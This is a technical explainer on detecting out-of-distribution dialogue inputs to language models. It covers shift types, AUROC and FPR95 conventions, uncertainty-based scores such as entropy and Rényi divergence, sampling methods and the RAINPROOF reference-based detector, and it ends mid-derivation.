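# Detecting Out-of-Distribution Dialogue Inputs to Language Models

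## Shifted dialogue and how detectors are scored

Out-of-distribution detection means noticing that an input differs in kind from a machine-learning model's training data. In dialogue, the aim is to notice this before an unreliable reply reaches the user. Research often starts with *MultiWOZ* (Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues, 2018), a collection of about 10,000 written service dialogues between people. The dialogues deal with hotels, restaurants, taxis, trains, attractions, hospitals and police stations in Cambridge and average about 14 turns, according to *Where is the context?* (2020), a critique of dialogue datasets. Online workers played the customers, each with a goal to pursue, and a human played the booking system.

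Suppose a developer tunes a language model on these conversations so that it answers like a booking agent, and the model then receives the transcript of a phone call in which two strangers chat about their gardens. The model still replies, and it might well offer a guesthouse, even though neither caller wants to book anything. Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022) tested detectors on almost exactly this case in *RAINPROOF*, using a MultiWOZ-tuned version of the conversational model DialoGPT and calls from Switchboard, a corpus of telephone conversations.

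### Scores, thresholds and two families of detector

An input is in-distribution when it comes from the same kind of data that developers used to train or tune the model, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from a different kind. A dialogue shift is a change in the kind of conversation a model receives, such as from hotel booking to small talk. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) applies the distinction to whole datasets. The data a model receives in use are in-distribution if the joint distribution P(X, Y) of inputs X and correct outputs Y is the same as in training, and OOD if it differs. This definition is of limited help to a detector, which has to judge a single conversation. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition for single inputs: x is OOD if p_ID(x) < ε, where p_ID(x) is the probability density of x under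 the normal data and ε is a small cut-off.

Nobody can write down p_ID for human conversation, so a detector computes a substitute, the anomaly score a(x), and flags the input when a(x) exceeds a threshold γ. The score need not be a probability, as long as it generally ranks odd inputs above ordinary ones. Hofmann and colleagues reverse the sign, so low scores mark the odd inputs and only the direction of the comparison changes. The developer must choose γ separately, which is hard without shifted examples to test it on.

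Many scores start from the next-token distribution. A language model writes its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one token to add to the reply. These probabilities, which sum to one, are the next-token distribution. A 20-token reply therefore produces 20 distributions, each with tens of thousands of entries. Darrin and colleagues build their own detectors from these distributions alone, because companies often release models behind an interface that hides the internal states.

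Uncertainty-based detectors compute the anomaly score from the model's own predictions on the input and store no examples. They assume that a booking model's predictions look different when a customer asks for a hotel than when a stranger talks about tomatoes. Reference-based detectors store examples of normal conversation, called a reference set, and score a new input by its distance from them. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (Lang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) instead separates scores based on output probabilities from scores based on a model's internal features. The two divisions mostly match, but one of Darrin and colleagues' detectors compares output probabilities with stored output probabilities, so it is output-based in the survey's terms and reference-based by the definition above.

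A developer with many shifted conversations could skip both families and train a classifier to recognise such conversations. Lang and colleagues consider it impractical to collect examples of every unseen case, since language allows endless combinations, and a small sample can bias the classifier towards the shifts it contains.

### Kinds of dialogue shift

The phone call changes both domain and register, because the subject and the manner of speaking are both new. Most of the shifts in Darrin and colleagues' dialogue tests are of this kind, with transcripts of meetings, everyday chat and scripted emotional scenes serving as the out-of-distribution conversations.

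A user can also stay in the expected register but ask for something the system cannot do. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a personal-finance assistant that correctly handles a question about an account balance but mistakes an unsupported request for a supported one and gives an unrelated answer. The paper's dataset, CLINC150, contains 22,500 short queries covering 150 supported intents (the actions a user may want), plus 1,200 queries that match none of them, such as "how are my sports teams doing". The language model BERT, tuned as a classifier, sorted the supported queries with at least 96% accuracy in most conditions, but no system caught more than 66% of the out-of-scope queries, even with extra out-of-scope examples in training. These figures date from 2019, but the problem remains.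 In *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025) worked on a commercial system with tens of thousands of user interactions a day. Their design passes a query to a large language model only when the intent classifier, which takes less compute, is uncertain.

Sometimes the conversation is of the right kind, but part of it is missing or garbled. Lee, Park and Choi (2021), in *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty under Distributional Shift on Dialogue Dataset*, damaged everyday dialogues to varying degrees, either by deleting the earliest sentences or by replacing words with synonyms absent from the training data. They then had a BERT-based model pick the true next line from ten candidates. As the damage grew, the model became less accurate and its confidence matched its accuracy less closely. Dialogues that were originally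 short did not cause these problems, so the harm came from losing information rather than from short length. The word replacement results are harder to interpret, because swapping in common words did almost as much harm as swapping in unknown ones. Lee and colleagues attributed this to poor substitutions that damaged the meaning.

Language models sometimes still answer correctly despite deleted, replaced or misspelt input, as Garg and Beck (2026) describe in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, a study of five pretrained models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. A detector that flags every corrupted message would therefore stop some correct replies. Long conversations can also lose information without any outside damage. *Drift No More?* (2025) uses the term "context drift" for the gradual degradation of the conversational state from which a model generates its replies.

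The last kind is a mismatch, an unusual combination of ordinary parts. Chen and Yu (2021), in *GOLD*, describe dialogue breakdowns in which a user's sentence is plausible by itself but makes no sense at that point in the conversation, perhaps because of an earlier misunderstanding. Sudden changes of topic are a related difficulty. *Beyond Continuity* (2026) notes that research on long conversations usually assumes a coherent topic, and tests how well language models notice that a user has switched topics. A detector that examines only the latest message cannot catch either problem, because the anomaly lies in how that message relates to earlier turns.

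Mismatch is easiest to see when the input includes pictures. Gao, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *'No' Matters*, consider a system for which "cat" is a known label and "sport" is not. They score each pair of dialogue and image by

g = s^γ × [α·s_I + (1 − α)·s_T],

where s is the similarity between dialogue and image, s_I and s_T measure how well the image and the dialogue fit the known labels, and α sets the weight of the image. The exponent γ here is a tuning constant and has nothing to do with the threshold. A low g marks an anomaly. If people discuss a cat next to a photograph of a football match, the dialogue fits a known label and the bracket may be large, but s is small and pulls the product down. If they discuss football next to the same photograph, s is large and the bracket is small. Multiplying the terms lets one score respond to both cases.

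### Background and semantic shift, near and far

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) draws a second distinction, which cuts across these kinds. It divides the features of a text into semantic features, which help to predict its label, and background features, which do not. For a label y, background features satisfy p(φ_b | y) = p(φ_b), while semantic features satisfy p(φ_s | y) ≠ p(φ_s). Background shift is a change in background features, typically style and vocabulary. For example, when a system that classifies film reviews as positive or negative receives book reviews, "book" replaces "movie", but "best" and "beautifully" still signal praise. Semantic shift is a change in the content asked about, as when a flight-booking system gets a request for meal vouchers. Lang and colleagues use "non-semantic shift" for roughly what is called background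 shift here, and Tamang and colleagues speak of covariate shift, in which P(X) changes while P(Y | X) stays the same.

The definition assumes labels, which an intent classifier has but a model that writes free replies does not. For generated dialogue, the distinction is therefore a looser one between how people talk and what they ask for. The garden call differs from MultiWOZ in both ways, so a good score on it does not show which difference the detector picked up. Background shift can also be harmless. When Arora and colleagues tested a film-review classifier on reviews of businesses, its accuracy was 94.4%, slightly above the 93.8% it reached on film reviews.

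Shifts also differ in how far they take the input from normal data. For a banking assistant, a request for a joke is a far shift, and a question about a banking service it doesn't offer is a near one. In *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021) built two datasets of near requests, which are inside the system's domain but outside its scope. They found that pretrained models handled both these and more general out-of-scope requests poorly, especially when the system had to tell apart many similar intents after only a few examples of each. Larson and colleagues had already criticized earlier tests for taking their OOD examples from a few coherent classes very unlike the normal data. Such tests are weak evidence of how a detector will handle the near requests that real users make when they only partly know what a system can do.

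### What counts as normal

All of this assumes that someone can say what the normal data are. Darrin and colleagues chose specialised models because it is fairly obvious which conversations fall outside the range of a model tuned on service bookings. Even then, that range is defined only by the tuning data. DialoGPT was trained on a large amount of conversation before it was tuned on MultiWOZ, so casual chat may be very different from the tuning data without being new to the model.

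The boundary is much harder to draw for a general chat model. Hofmann and colleagues note that developers keep the training data private, that the data are so broad that OOD examples are difficult to find, and that training has several phases with different data, so it is unclear which phase's data p_ID should describe. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids these problems by using a toy model trained from scratch on simple machine-written stories that should contain no typos, so a typo is OOD almost by construction. There is no such guarantee for a model trained on much of the internet. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that the relevant distribution for a language model includes goals and interaction protocols as well as texts, so a familiar sentence can appear in an unfamiliar situation, such as when the model has to use a new tool.

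The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) points out that large models are still bounded by their training data and still meet domain shifts and rare cases that lead to confident errors. The most practical approach is probably to define "normal" by the model's job. For example, a bank that deploys a general model can treat its own past customer conversations as in-distribution. The drawback is that OOD then means "outside this service" and no longer implies that the model will answer badly.

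### AUROC

The most common measure of a detector is the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen shifted input gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one. Take three shifted inputs with scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and three normal inputs with scores 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which makes nine pairs. The shifted inputs at 0.9 and 0.6 each beat all three normal ones. The one at 0.4 beats 0.3 and 0.2 but loses to 0.5. Eight pairs of nine are in the right order, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A coin toss would average 0.5, and a perfect detector reaches 1. (The appendix of Darrin and colleagues prints the inequality the wrong way round, but their result tables follow the usual reading, in which higher is better.)

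AUROC can also be used to compare any two other groups. Garg and Beck trained a simple probe on a model's early internal state to predict whether a corrupted prompt would end in a wrong answer. The probe reached a mean AUROC of 0.78, which means that when a prompt that led to a wrong answer was paired with one that didn't, the first got the higher score 78% of the time on average.

AUROC needs no threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors, but running a detector requires choosing one. AUROC also doesn't account for how rare shifted inputs are. Chen and Yu therefore also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on the share of flagged inputs that are out of scope. One of their test sets has 2,708 in-scope examples and only 168 out-of-scope ones.

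### FPR95 and its two conventions

FPR95 is a detector's false positive rate at the threshold where its true positive rate is 95%. Lower is better, but papers differ in which class they treat as positive.

Darrin and colleagues count shifted inputs as positive. They lower the threshold until the detector catches 95% of shifted inputs, then report the share of normal inputs it wrongly flags. Chen and Yu do the same, as do Arora and colleagues, who call the measure FAR95, for false alarm rate. Hofmann and colleagues instead set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of normal inputs, and their FPR95 is the share of shifted inputs it wrongly accepts. The survey by Lang and colleagues also uses this second definition.

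The choice of convention can change the FPR95 a great deal. Imagine 100 normal and 100 shifted conversations. Ninety of the shifted ones score above every normal one, and the scores of the other ten are spread evenly among the normal scores. To catch 95 shifted conversations, the detector has to catch five of those ten, which puts the threshold in the middle of the normal scores and flags about 50 normal conversations. The FPR95 is therefore about 50% under Darrin and colleagues' convention. The AP-OOD convention instead requires the detector to accept 95 normal conversations. The threshold can then sit near the top of the normal scores, where the detector misses only nine or ten shifted conversations, so the FPR95 is about 10%. The detector, the data and the AUROC of 0.95 are the same in both cases.

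FPR95 figures from papers with different conventions are not comparable, even on the same data. Hofmann and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 4.67% for news summarisation, which is the share of shifted inputs the detector misses. In Darrin and colleagues' dialogue tests, FPR95 is the share of unshifted inputs the detector wrongly flags.

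## Scores from the model's own uncertainty

An uncertainty-based detector needs only the next-token probabilities that the model already computes as it writes a reply. Suppose the reply has n tokens, y_1 to y_n, and let p_t be the next-token distribution at step t, so that p_t(i) is the probability of token i. Most of these detectors turn each p_t into one number and average the n numbers. They differ mainly in how much of p_t they use, from a single probability to the whole distribution.

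### Likelihood and maximum probability

The simplest score uses only the probabilities of the tokens that ended up in the reply:

a_L = −(1/n) Σ_t log p_t(y_t).

The score a_L is the negative log-likelihood per token. If the three tokens of a short reply had probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5, a_L would be (log 16)/3, or about 0.92. Logarithms here and below are natural. Perplexity is exp(a_L), here about 2.5, so the model was roughly as unsure as if it had picked each token from 2.5 equally likely ones. Exponentiation preserves the ranking of replies, so perplexity and a_L have the same AUROC.

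Dividing by n can change which reply scores as more uncertain, and Darrin and colleagues print the formula both with and without it. Without the division, a ten-token reply with a probability of 0.5 at every step scores 6.9, while a two-token reply with a probability of 0.1 at both steps scores 4.6, even though the model was far less sure of the short reply.

Maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the probability of the most likely token at each step, max_i p_t(i), averaged over the reply. It is high when the model is confident, so a detector has to reverse it to get an anomaly score. Under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, MSP and perplexity use the same n probabilities. MSP is their arithmetic mean, and perplexity is one divided by their geometric mean, so a single very uncertain step affects perplexity more. For example, top probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give the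 same MSP as 0.5 and 0.5, but the perplexity is 3.3 for the first pair and 2 for the second.

### Entropy on a four-word vocabulary

MSP ignores everything below the top token. Take a vocabulary of four words, "hotel", "taxi", "train" and "tomato". The distribution (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) favours "hotel" and spreads the rest evenly, while (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0) leaves "taxi" as the only alternative. The maximum is 0.7 in both cases. Entropy,

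H(p) = −Σ_i p(i) log p(i),

tells them apart: it is 0.94 nats for the spread-out distribution and 0.61 nats for the two-way one. It would be 0 if the model were certain and log 4, or 1.39, if all four words were equally likely. In a realistic vocabulary the difference can be much larger. With 0.7 on one token and the other 0.3 spread evenly over 49,999 tokens, the entropy is 3.86 nats.

Mean token entropy is the average of H(p_t) over the reply. It is one of the standard scores in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2024), which describes and compares methods in the open-source package LM-Polygraph.

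### Energy

A language model first computes a raw number for each token, the logit f_t(i), and the softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities:

p_t(i) = exp(f_t(i)/T) / Σ_j exp(f_t(j)/T),

where T is the temperature. The energy score uses the denominator, which the conversion otherwise discards:

a_E = −(T/n) Σ_t log Σ_i exp(f_t(i)/T).

Adding 10 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but lowers the energy by 10. Using energy as a score assumes that familiar inputs produce larger logits overall. Darrin and colleagues object that it measures the total mass before normalisation but ignores how that mass is distributed. At temperature 1, for example, the logits (10, 0, 0, 0) and (8.6, 8.6, 8.6, 8.6) have almost the same energy, although the first set gives nearly all the probability to one option and the second divides it equally among four. Computing energy also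 requires the logits, which an interface that returns only probabilities doesn't provide.

### Divergence from the uniform distribution

Darrin and colleagues propose to measure how far each p_t lies from the uniform distribution u, which gives every one of the V tokens in the vocabulary the probability 1/V. One of their two measures is the Rényi divergence, a family of measures of difference with a parameter α:

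D_α(p‖u) = 1/(α − 1) · log Σ_i p(i)^α / u(i)^(α−1).

Because u is constant, the divergence simplifies to log V − H_α(p), where H_α is a generalised entropy that becomes ordinary entropy as α approaches 1. The divergence therefore falls as this entropy rises, and α is an extra parameter to tune. At α = 0 the divergence depends only on how many tokens have nonzero probability. As α grows without limit it depends only on the largest probability, so MSP on a single step is a limiting case. Small values of α give more weight to the tail, the many tokens to which the model gives low probability.

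Their other measure is the Fisher-Rao distance,

FR(p, u) = (2/π) · arccos Σ_i √(p(i)·u(i)),

which runs from 0 to 1. For the four-word vocabulary, the scores come out as follows.

| Score for one step | (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0) | A high value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 0.70 | 0.70 | confident |
| Maximum probability at temperature 2 | 0.47 | 0.60 | confident |
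| Entropy | 0.94 | 0.61 | unsure |
| Rényi divergence from uniform, α = 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.74 | confident |
| Fisher-Rao distance from uniform | 0.30 | 0.51 | confident |

At α = 0.5 the Rényi divergence equals −2 log Σ_i √(p(i)·u(i)), so it contains the same sum as the Fisher-Rao distance. On a single step, both measures rank distributions in the same order. Their rankings can differ only after averaging over steps, because the two measures space values differently. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the Fisher-Rao distance is 0.997 for a step that puts all probability on one token and 0.996 for a step that splits it 0.7 to 0.3 between two, while the Rényi divergences are 10.8 and 10.2.

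That disagreement can change how models rank. *Is Your Model Fairly Certain?* (2025) uses the Rényi divergence and the Fisher-Rao distance in a fairness measure and ranks eight language models with each. Pythia-1B ranks first with the Rényi divergence and sixth with the Fisher-Rao distance, although a different α may also have contributed. The paper recommends perplexity instead because it is easier to interpret, and cites recent comparisons in which perplexity performs well against newer methods.

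Darrin and colleagues had better results with the full distribution, at least in translation. They gave translation models sentences in a language the model was not built for, such as Catalan for a Spanish-to-English model. The average AUROC was 0.95 for the Rényi divergence, 0.93 for Fisher-Rao, 0.89 for energy, 0.87 for MSP and 0.78 for likelihood. (In dialogue the Rényi score is weaker and falls behind the reference-based methods.)

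The order was very different when they tested NLLB, a translation model for a very large number of languages, on sentences that did not match the source-language label in the prompt. Likelihood reached 0.80, MSP 0.71 and the Rényi divergence only 0.57. Their explanation is that NLLB had been trained on the languages, so only the combination of label and sentence was wrong. This is a mismatch in the sense used earlier for dialogue, and a score that detects unfamiliar material well may detect mismatches badly.

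### Temperature and alpha

A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution. Raising it from 1 to 2 takes the square root of every probability and rescales the results to sum to one. Because the rescaling depends on the tail, the maximum probability at temperature 2 separates two distributions that it could not separate at temperature 1, as the second row of the table shows. The score can use a different temperature from the one used to generate the reply.

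Darrin and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 and a temperature of 2 for the divergence from uniform. They also argue that their score is easier to tune than the older ones. In their tests, the best temperature for MSP and energy varied between datasets, whereas some combinations of α and temperature worked consistently for the Rényi score. This would be a real advantage, because a developer can't choose a temperature for each kind of shift in advance.

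The recommendation comes from language shifts in translation, though, and the settings were chosen by how well they detected shifted examples, so a developer without such examples cannot repeat the process. At most steps, a dialogue model has many more acceptable next words than a translation model, so there is little reason to expect the same values to be best for both. LM-Polygraph nevertheless uses both values as defaults in its Rényi score, and the same default temperature in its *lm_polygraph.estimators.fisher_rao module*.

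### Averaging over a reply

All the scores so far give every token equal weight. Suppose a booking model writes 20 tokens, 19 of them with an entropy of 0.1 and one, the name of the hotel, with an entropy of 3. The average is about 0.25, the same as for a reply with an entropy of 0.25 throughout, so it hides the high entropy of the one token that matters. *Adaptive Retrieval Without Self-Knowledge?* (2025) lists several alternatives, including the maximum, minimum and median token entropy, and SAR (Shifting Attention to more Relevant), which gives extra weight to the tokens that carry the meaning.

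*Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* describes a different kind of correction, pointwise mutual information, which compares the reply's probability given the user's input with its probability given no input. A stock phrase such as "thank you for calling" is likely either way, so it contributes little. A variant applies the correction only at steps where the entropy exceeds a set level.

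In their tests, Darrin and colleagues found nothing better than the mean. The minimum and maximum gave no interesting results, and the standard deviation did fairly well but worse than the mean.

The order of scoring and averaging matters a great deal. One can score each step and average the scores, or average the distributions and score the result. Darrin and colleagues tested the second method by measuring how far the average of a reply's next-token distributions, called its bag of distributions, was from uniform. This score did not detect OOD inputs, and filtering with it did not improve translations. They suspect that averaging the distributions loses information about the uncertainty at each step.

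Averaging a model's word distributions can hide how certain it was at each step. If a model with a four-word vocabulary gives "hotel" probability 1 at one step and "taxi" probability 1 at the next, the two distributions are (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), and their average is (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). A model that gives each of the two words probability 0.5 at both steps has the same average. The entropy at each step is 0 for the first reply and 0.69 for the second, but the entropy of the average is 0.69 for both. Any reply that uses varied words has a spread-out average, however certain the model was of each one. The bag of distributions still records which words were likely, and a reference-based detector can use that.

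### Which end of the scale is anomalous?

Divergence from uniform is high when the model is confident. If unfamiliar input makes a model less confident, as is usually assumed, a low divergence should indicate an OOD input. Darrin and colleagues instead flag an input when its score is above the threshold. They treat the uniform distribution as "normality" and expect OOD inputs to produce distributions far from it. They also describe the divergence as the model's average uncertainty, although it rises with confidence.

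Darrin and colleagues reverse the AUROC inequality in their appendix, which would suit the divergence from uniform if normal inputs make the model more confident. But the false positive rate in the same appendix still counts high scores as OOD. The formulas for the older scores also differ in direction, since likelihood and energy rise with uncertainty while MSP falls. To produce meaningful tables, Darrin and colleagues must have fixed a direction for each score in their code, but we can't tell from the formulas which they chose.

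The correlations Darrin and colleagues report between scores and translation quality are weak evidence that the tables use the negative of the divergence. The Rényi score had a correlation of −0.48 with BERTScore, an automatic measure of translation quality, so high scores went with bad translations. This fits a negated divergence, which is high when the model is uncertain. It could also happen without the minus sign if the model was very confident in its bad translations. Some of the examples make this plausible, since the Spanish model copied several Catalan sentences word for word and answered another with a long run of the letter "a". A model can give the next token a high probability while it copies or repeats itself. The likelihood row doesn't settle the question either. Darrin and colleagues read it as showing that more likely translations of normal input were better, but the positive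 correlation in the row fits that reading only if they dropped the minus sign in their formula.

They released their benchmark code as ToddBenchmark. The closest evidence about its companion library, Todd, is LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.renyi_neg*, which LM-Polygraph's developers adapted from Todd. The function computes the divergence without negating it. With a four-word vocabulary and α = 0.5, it returns −1.39 for a completely certain step and −2.77 for a uniform one. The values are negative because the function subtracts log V where the formula adds it, which shifts all scores equally and doesn't change their ranking. High values therefore indicate confidence, but according to the accompanying description they indicate uncertainty.

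The adapted function doesn't specify whether high or low scores indicate OOD inputs, so it remains unclear which direction the published tables used. Anyone who reuses the score should test both directions on a few odd conversations, because reversing a score turns an AUROC of 0.8 into 0.2.

### Sampling several answers

The scores above need token probabilities, and a company that offers its model as a web service usually withholds the full distributions, as *LM-Polygraph* (2023), the paper that introduced the package, points out. A developer can still send the same input several times and compare the answers. Semantic entropy, the best-known method of this kind, has three steps. The model generates a set of answers, a second model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another sorts them into groups with the same meaning, and the detector computes the entropy over the groups:

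U_SE = −Σ_i p(C_i | x) log p(C_i | x),

where p(C_i | x) is the probability of group C_i for the input x. Where the service hides probabilities, the share of answers in each group can take its place.

Suppose a customer asks for a quiet place to stay and the model answers ten times, each time in different words. Six answers recommend one guesthouse, three recommend a second, and one recommends a third. If the detector groups the answers by guesthouse, the entropy is 0.90 nats. If it treated each wording as a separate answer, the entropy would be log 10, or 2.30 nats, and most of that would reflect phrasing.

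A related method scores the similarity of every pair of answers instead of sorting them into distinct groups. It treats the answers as points in a network, with the similarities as link strengths, and computes U = Σ_k max(0, 1 − λ_k), where the λ_k are the eigenvalues of the network's normalised Laplacian matrix. U is 1 if all answers mean the same and 2 if they split into two unrelated groups. When answers are partly similar, U acts as a continuous count of meanings.

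Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that such methods measure the wrong thing, because grouping answers and checking how tightly they cluster shows only whether a model is consistent. A model can give the same false answer every time, which Chen and colleagues call a confident hallucination, and resampling cannot expose it. They make the same criticism of P(true), which asks the model whether its own answer is true and measures the probability it assigns to "True".

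They also compared which questions from QASC, a question-answering dataset, each method scored as most uncertain with the model Qwen2.5-32B. The top 10% lists from semantic entropy and P(true) had an overlap of 0.08, measured as the number of questions on both lists divided by the number on either. Two random lists of that length would have an overlap of about 0.05. The eigenvalue method's list overlapped somewhat more with the other two, at 0.13 and 0.22. The scores also depend on the number of samples, the sampling temperature and the threshold for "same meaning", and there is no independent way to tell which settings are right.

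The point about consistency is hard to dispute and also applies to detectors of dialogue shift. If a booking model offers the garden callers the same guesthouse ten times out of ten, its semantic entropy is zero. Chen and colleagues' label "unsupervised clustering" fits less well. They concede that P(true) works differently from the other methods, and their claim that it clusters the model's internal beliefs relies on a plot of hidden states. Low overlap between methods also doesn't show that all of them are useless, since one could be much better than the others.

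Even on this account, token entropy and perplexity are not clustering methods, but Chen and colleagues say that both have performed poorly on free-form answers. This seems to conflict with the comparisons that *Is Your Model Fairly Certain?* cites in favour of perplexity. Single-reply scores also face the same basic objection as clustering methods, because they too are derived from the model itself. To address this, Chen and colleagues propose training and testing such methods against facts established outside the model.

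### From OOD scores to hallucinations

Sampling also takes a lot of compute, and answers to questions that require reasoning are hard to compare because many lines of reasoning can be valid. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, therefore went back to scoring a single reply. They treat each step of generation as a classification problem with one class per token, so they can use OOD scores from image recognition. Just before the model predicts a token, it has a feature vector z, which the last layer compares with a weight vector w_c for every token c. The scores use the geometry of z and these weight vectors, so they need access to the model's internals but no stored conversations.

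One of the two scores, NCI, measures how well z lines up with the weight vector of the predicted token ĉ, after subtracting the mean μ of the training features:

s_NCI = cos(w_ĉ, z − μ) · ‖w_ĉ‖.

The other, fDBD, measures how far z would have to move before another token c had the highest logit. This distance is at least the gap between the two tokens' logits divided by ‖w_ĉ − w_c‖. The score averages the distances over the alternative tokens and divides by ‖z − μ‖. Low values of either score indicate uncertainty, and both are averaged over the reply in the same way as entropy.

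Developers rarely publish their training data, so μ is usually unknown. Liu and colleagues replace it with the point where the logits differ least. In the Llama model they tested, that point is the origin, and NCI reduces to the top logit divided by the length of z.

The scores were tested with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on CSQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about common sense. AUROC here measures how well a score separates wrong answers from right ones. Perplexity reached 0.632 and NCI 0.661. NCI fell to 0.628 when its mean was computed from actual CSQA training questions instead of the mathematical stand-in. fDBD reached 0.682 when it averaged over the whole vocabulary and 0.692 with only the 1,000 likeliest alternatives. It still reached 0.686 with a single alternative, so most of the signal comes from comparing the top two tokens.

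These gains over perplexity are modest. The detector has to find the CSQA questions that the model gets wrong, and all the questions come from the same dataset. An OOD score can help with this task without being able to detect a shift to a new kind of conversation.

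## Divergence from a set of reference conversations

Entropy and related scores measure how spread out a model's predictions are, regardless of which words are most probable. If the vocabulary is "hotel", "taxi", "train" and "tomato", the distribution (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) favours "hotel" and (0.1, 0.1, 0.7, 0.1) favours "train". Both have a maximum of 0.7, an entropy of 0.94 and the same divergence from uniform, so none of these three scores distinguishes them. The Rényi divergence between the two distributions does, because at α = 0.5 it is 0.63, whereas it would be 0 if they were identical.

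The second detector that Darrin and colleagues propose in *RAINPROOF* compares the model's predictions on a new input with its stored predictions on normal conversations.

A single stored conversation wouldn't be enough. MultiWOZ contains many train bookings, so a reply that favours "train" is normal, but its divergence from the "hotel" reply is 0.63. The reply (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7), which favours "tomato", has the same divergence. If the developer also stores a reply that favours "train", the train input has an exact match and its score drops to 0, while the tomato input still has a divergence of 0.63 from every stored reply.

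### The detector step by step

Before the system goes live, the developer chooses a reference set of normal inputs and has the model reply to each one. For a reply of n tokens, the detector averages the n next-token distributions into a bag of distributions:

p̄(i) = (1/n) Σ_t p_t(i).

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each stored conversation becomes a list of 50,000 numbers that sum to one, however long the reply was.

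When a new input x arrives, the model writes a reply and the detector computes its bag q in the same way. It then measures the divergence D between q and each of the stored bags r_1 to r_m, and the smallest value is the anomaly score:

a(x) = min_j D(r_j ‖ q).

Averaging over all references instead of taking the closest one changes the results a great deal, at least for dialogue.

This comparison uses only the model's own replies. It excludes the human agent's real answers in MultiWOZ, and the user's words affect it only by changing what the model is likely to write. If the booking model's probabilities were the same for the garden callers as for an ordinary guesthouse request, the score would be close to zero.

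The bag of distributions comes from *InfoLM* (Colombo, Clavel and Piantanida, 2021), which measures how well a machine-written text matches a human-written one. InfoLM hides each word of a text in turn and has a language model predict it. In a sentence that calls something delicious, the model might give high probability to both "food" and "meal", so two texts can match even if they use different synonyms. The same should hold for booking replies, where "hotel" and "guesthouse" are often both likely, whichever one the model writes.

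Colombo and colleagues average over positions because comparing every position in one text with every position in the other takes too much computation. Two 20-token replies would require 400 comparisons instead of one, and the detector would have to repeat them for every reference. Darrin and colleagues give a similar reason and add that comparing replies step by step would require a separate reference set for each step.

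InfoLM gives rare tokens more weight in the average, since a shared rare word is better evidence of similarity than a shared common one. The RAINPROOF formula drops this feature and weights all steps equally, so steps where the model was about to write "the" or "is" probably make up much of each bag.

### Rényi and Fisher-Rao between two bags

Darrin and colleagues use the same two measures as for the divergence from uniform, with the uniform distribution replaced by a second bag. For distributions p and q,

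D_α(p‖q) = 1/(α − 1) · log Σ_i p(i)^α · q(i)^(1−α),

FR(p, q) = (2/π) · arccos Σ_i √(p(i)·q(i)).

For the "hotel" and "train" distributions, √(p(i)·q(i)) is 0.265 for each of those two words and 0.1 for each of the others, so the sum over all the words is 0.729. The Rényi divergence at α = 0.5 is −2 log 0.729, or 0.63, and the Fisher-Rao distance is 0.48. *Igeood* (Gomes) also uses the Fisher-Rao distance to detect OOD inputs, but combines information from a network's logits and internal features.

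At α = 0.5, both measures depend only on that sum. Each pair of bags needs only one comparison, so there are no step scores to average. Taking the minimum preserves the order, so with the same bags, the Fisher-Rao detector and the Rényi detector at α = 0.5 must have the same AUROC.

According to *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012), α = 0.5 is also the only value at which the Rényi divergence is symmetric. For any other α, the order of the distributions matters. The formula in *RAINPROOF* puts the stored bag first and the new input second.

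### Information projection

Finding the member of a set with the smallest divergence from a given distribution is an information projection. Van Erven and Harremoës define it for the Rényi divergence, again with the member of the set first, and prove a counterpart of Pythagoras's theorem. If P* is the projection of Q onto the set, then every member P satisfies

D_α(P‖Q) ≥ D_α(P‖P*) + D_α(P*‖Q).

The result requires the set to be α-convex, which roughly means that it also contains certain mixtures of its members. A list of stored bags contains no such mixtures, so the inequality need not hold for the detector, which in practice does a nearest-neighbour search.

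This matters when a normal reply combines several topics. Suppose the reference set has one bag that is nearly all "hotel", (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01), and one that is nearly all "train", (0.01, 0.01, 0.97, 0.01). A reply that covers both services equally has the bag (0.49, 0.01, 0.49, 0.01), the exact average of the two. Its score at α = 0.5 is still 0.50, because neither stored bag is close to it. The reference set therefore has to cover common combinations of topics as well as individual topics.

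### Why a small alpha helped

On dialogue, the Rényi detector worked best with α close to 0. Darrin and colleagues attribute this to the extra weight a low α puts on the tail, which they believe carries information about the context. It is unclear from this explanation whether the reference's tail or the input's matters, or why the tail should matter more in one direction than in the other.

A more precise account is possible, though it isn't in their paper. It starts from an identity that van Erven and Harremoës call skew symmetry. For α between 0 and 1,

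(1 − α) · D_α(P‖Q) = α · D_(1−α)(Q‖P).

Both sides are equal to −log Σ_i P(i)^α · Q(i)^(1−α), as one can check by inserting the definition. Now let P be a stored bag r and Q the input's bag q. Dividing by 1 − α gives

D_α(r‖q) = α/(1 − α) · D_(1−α)(q‖r).

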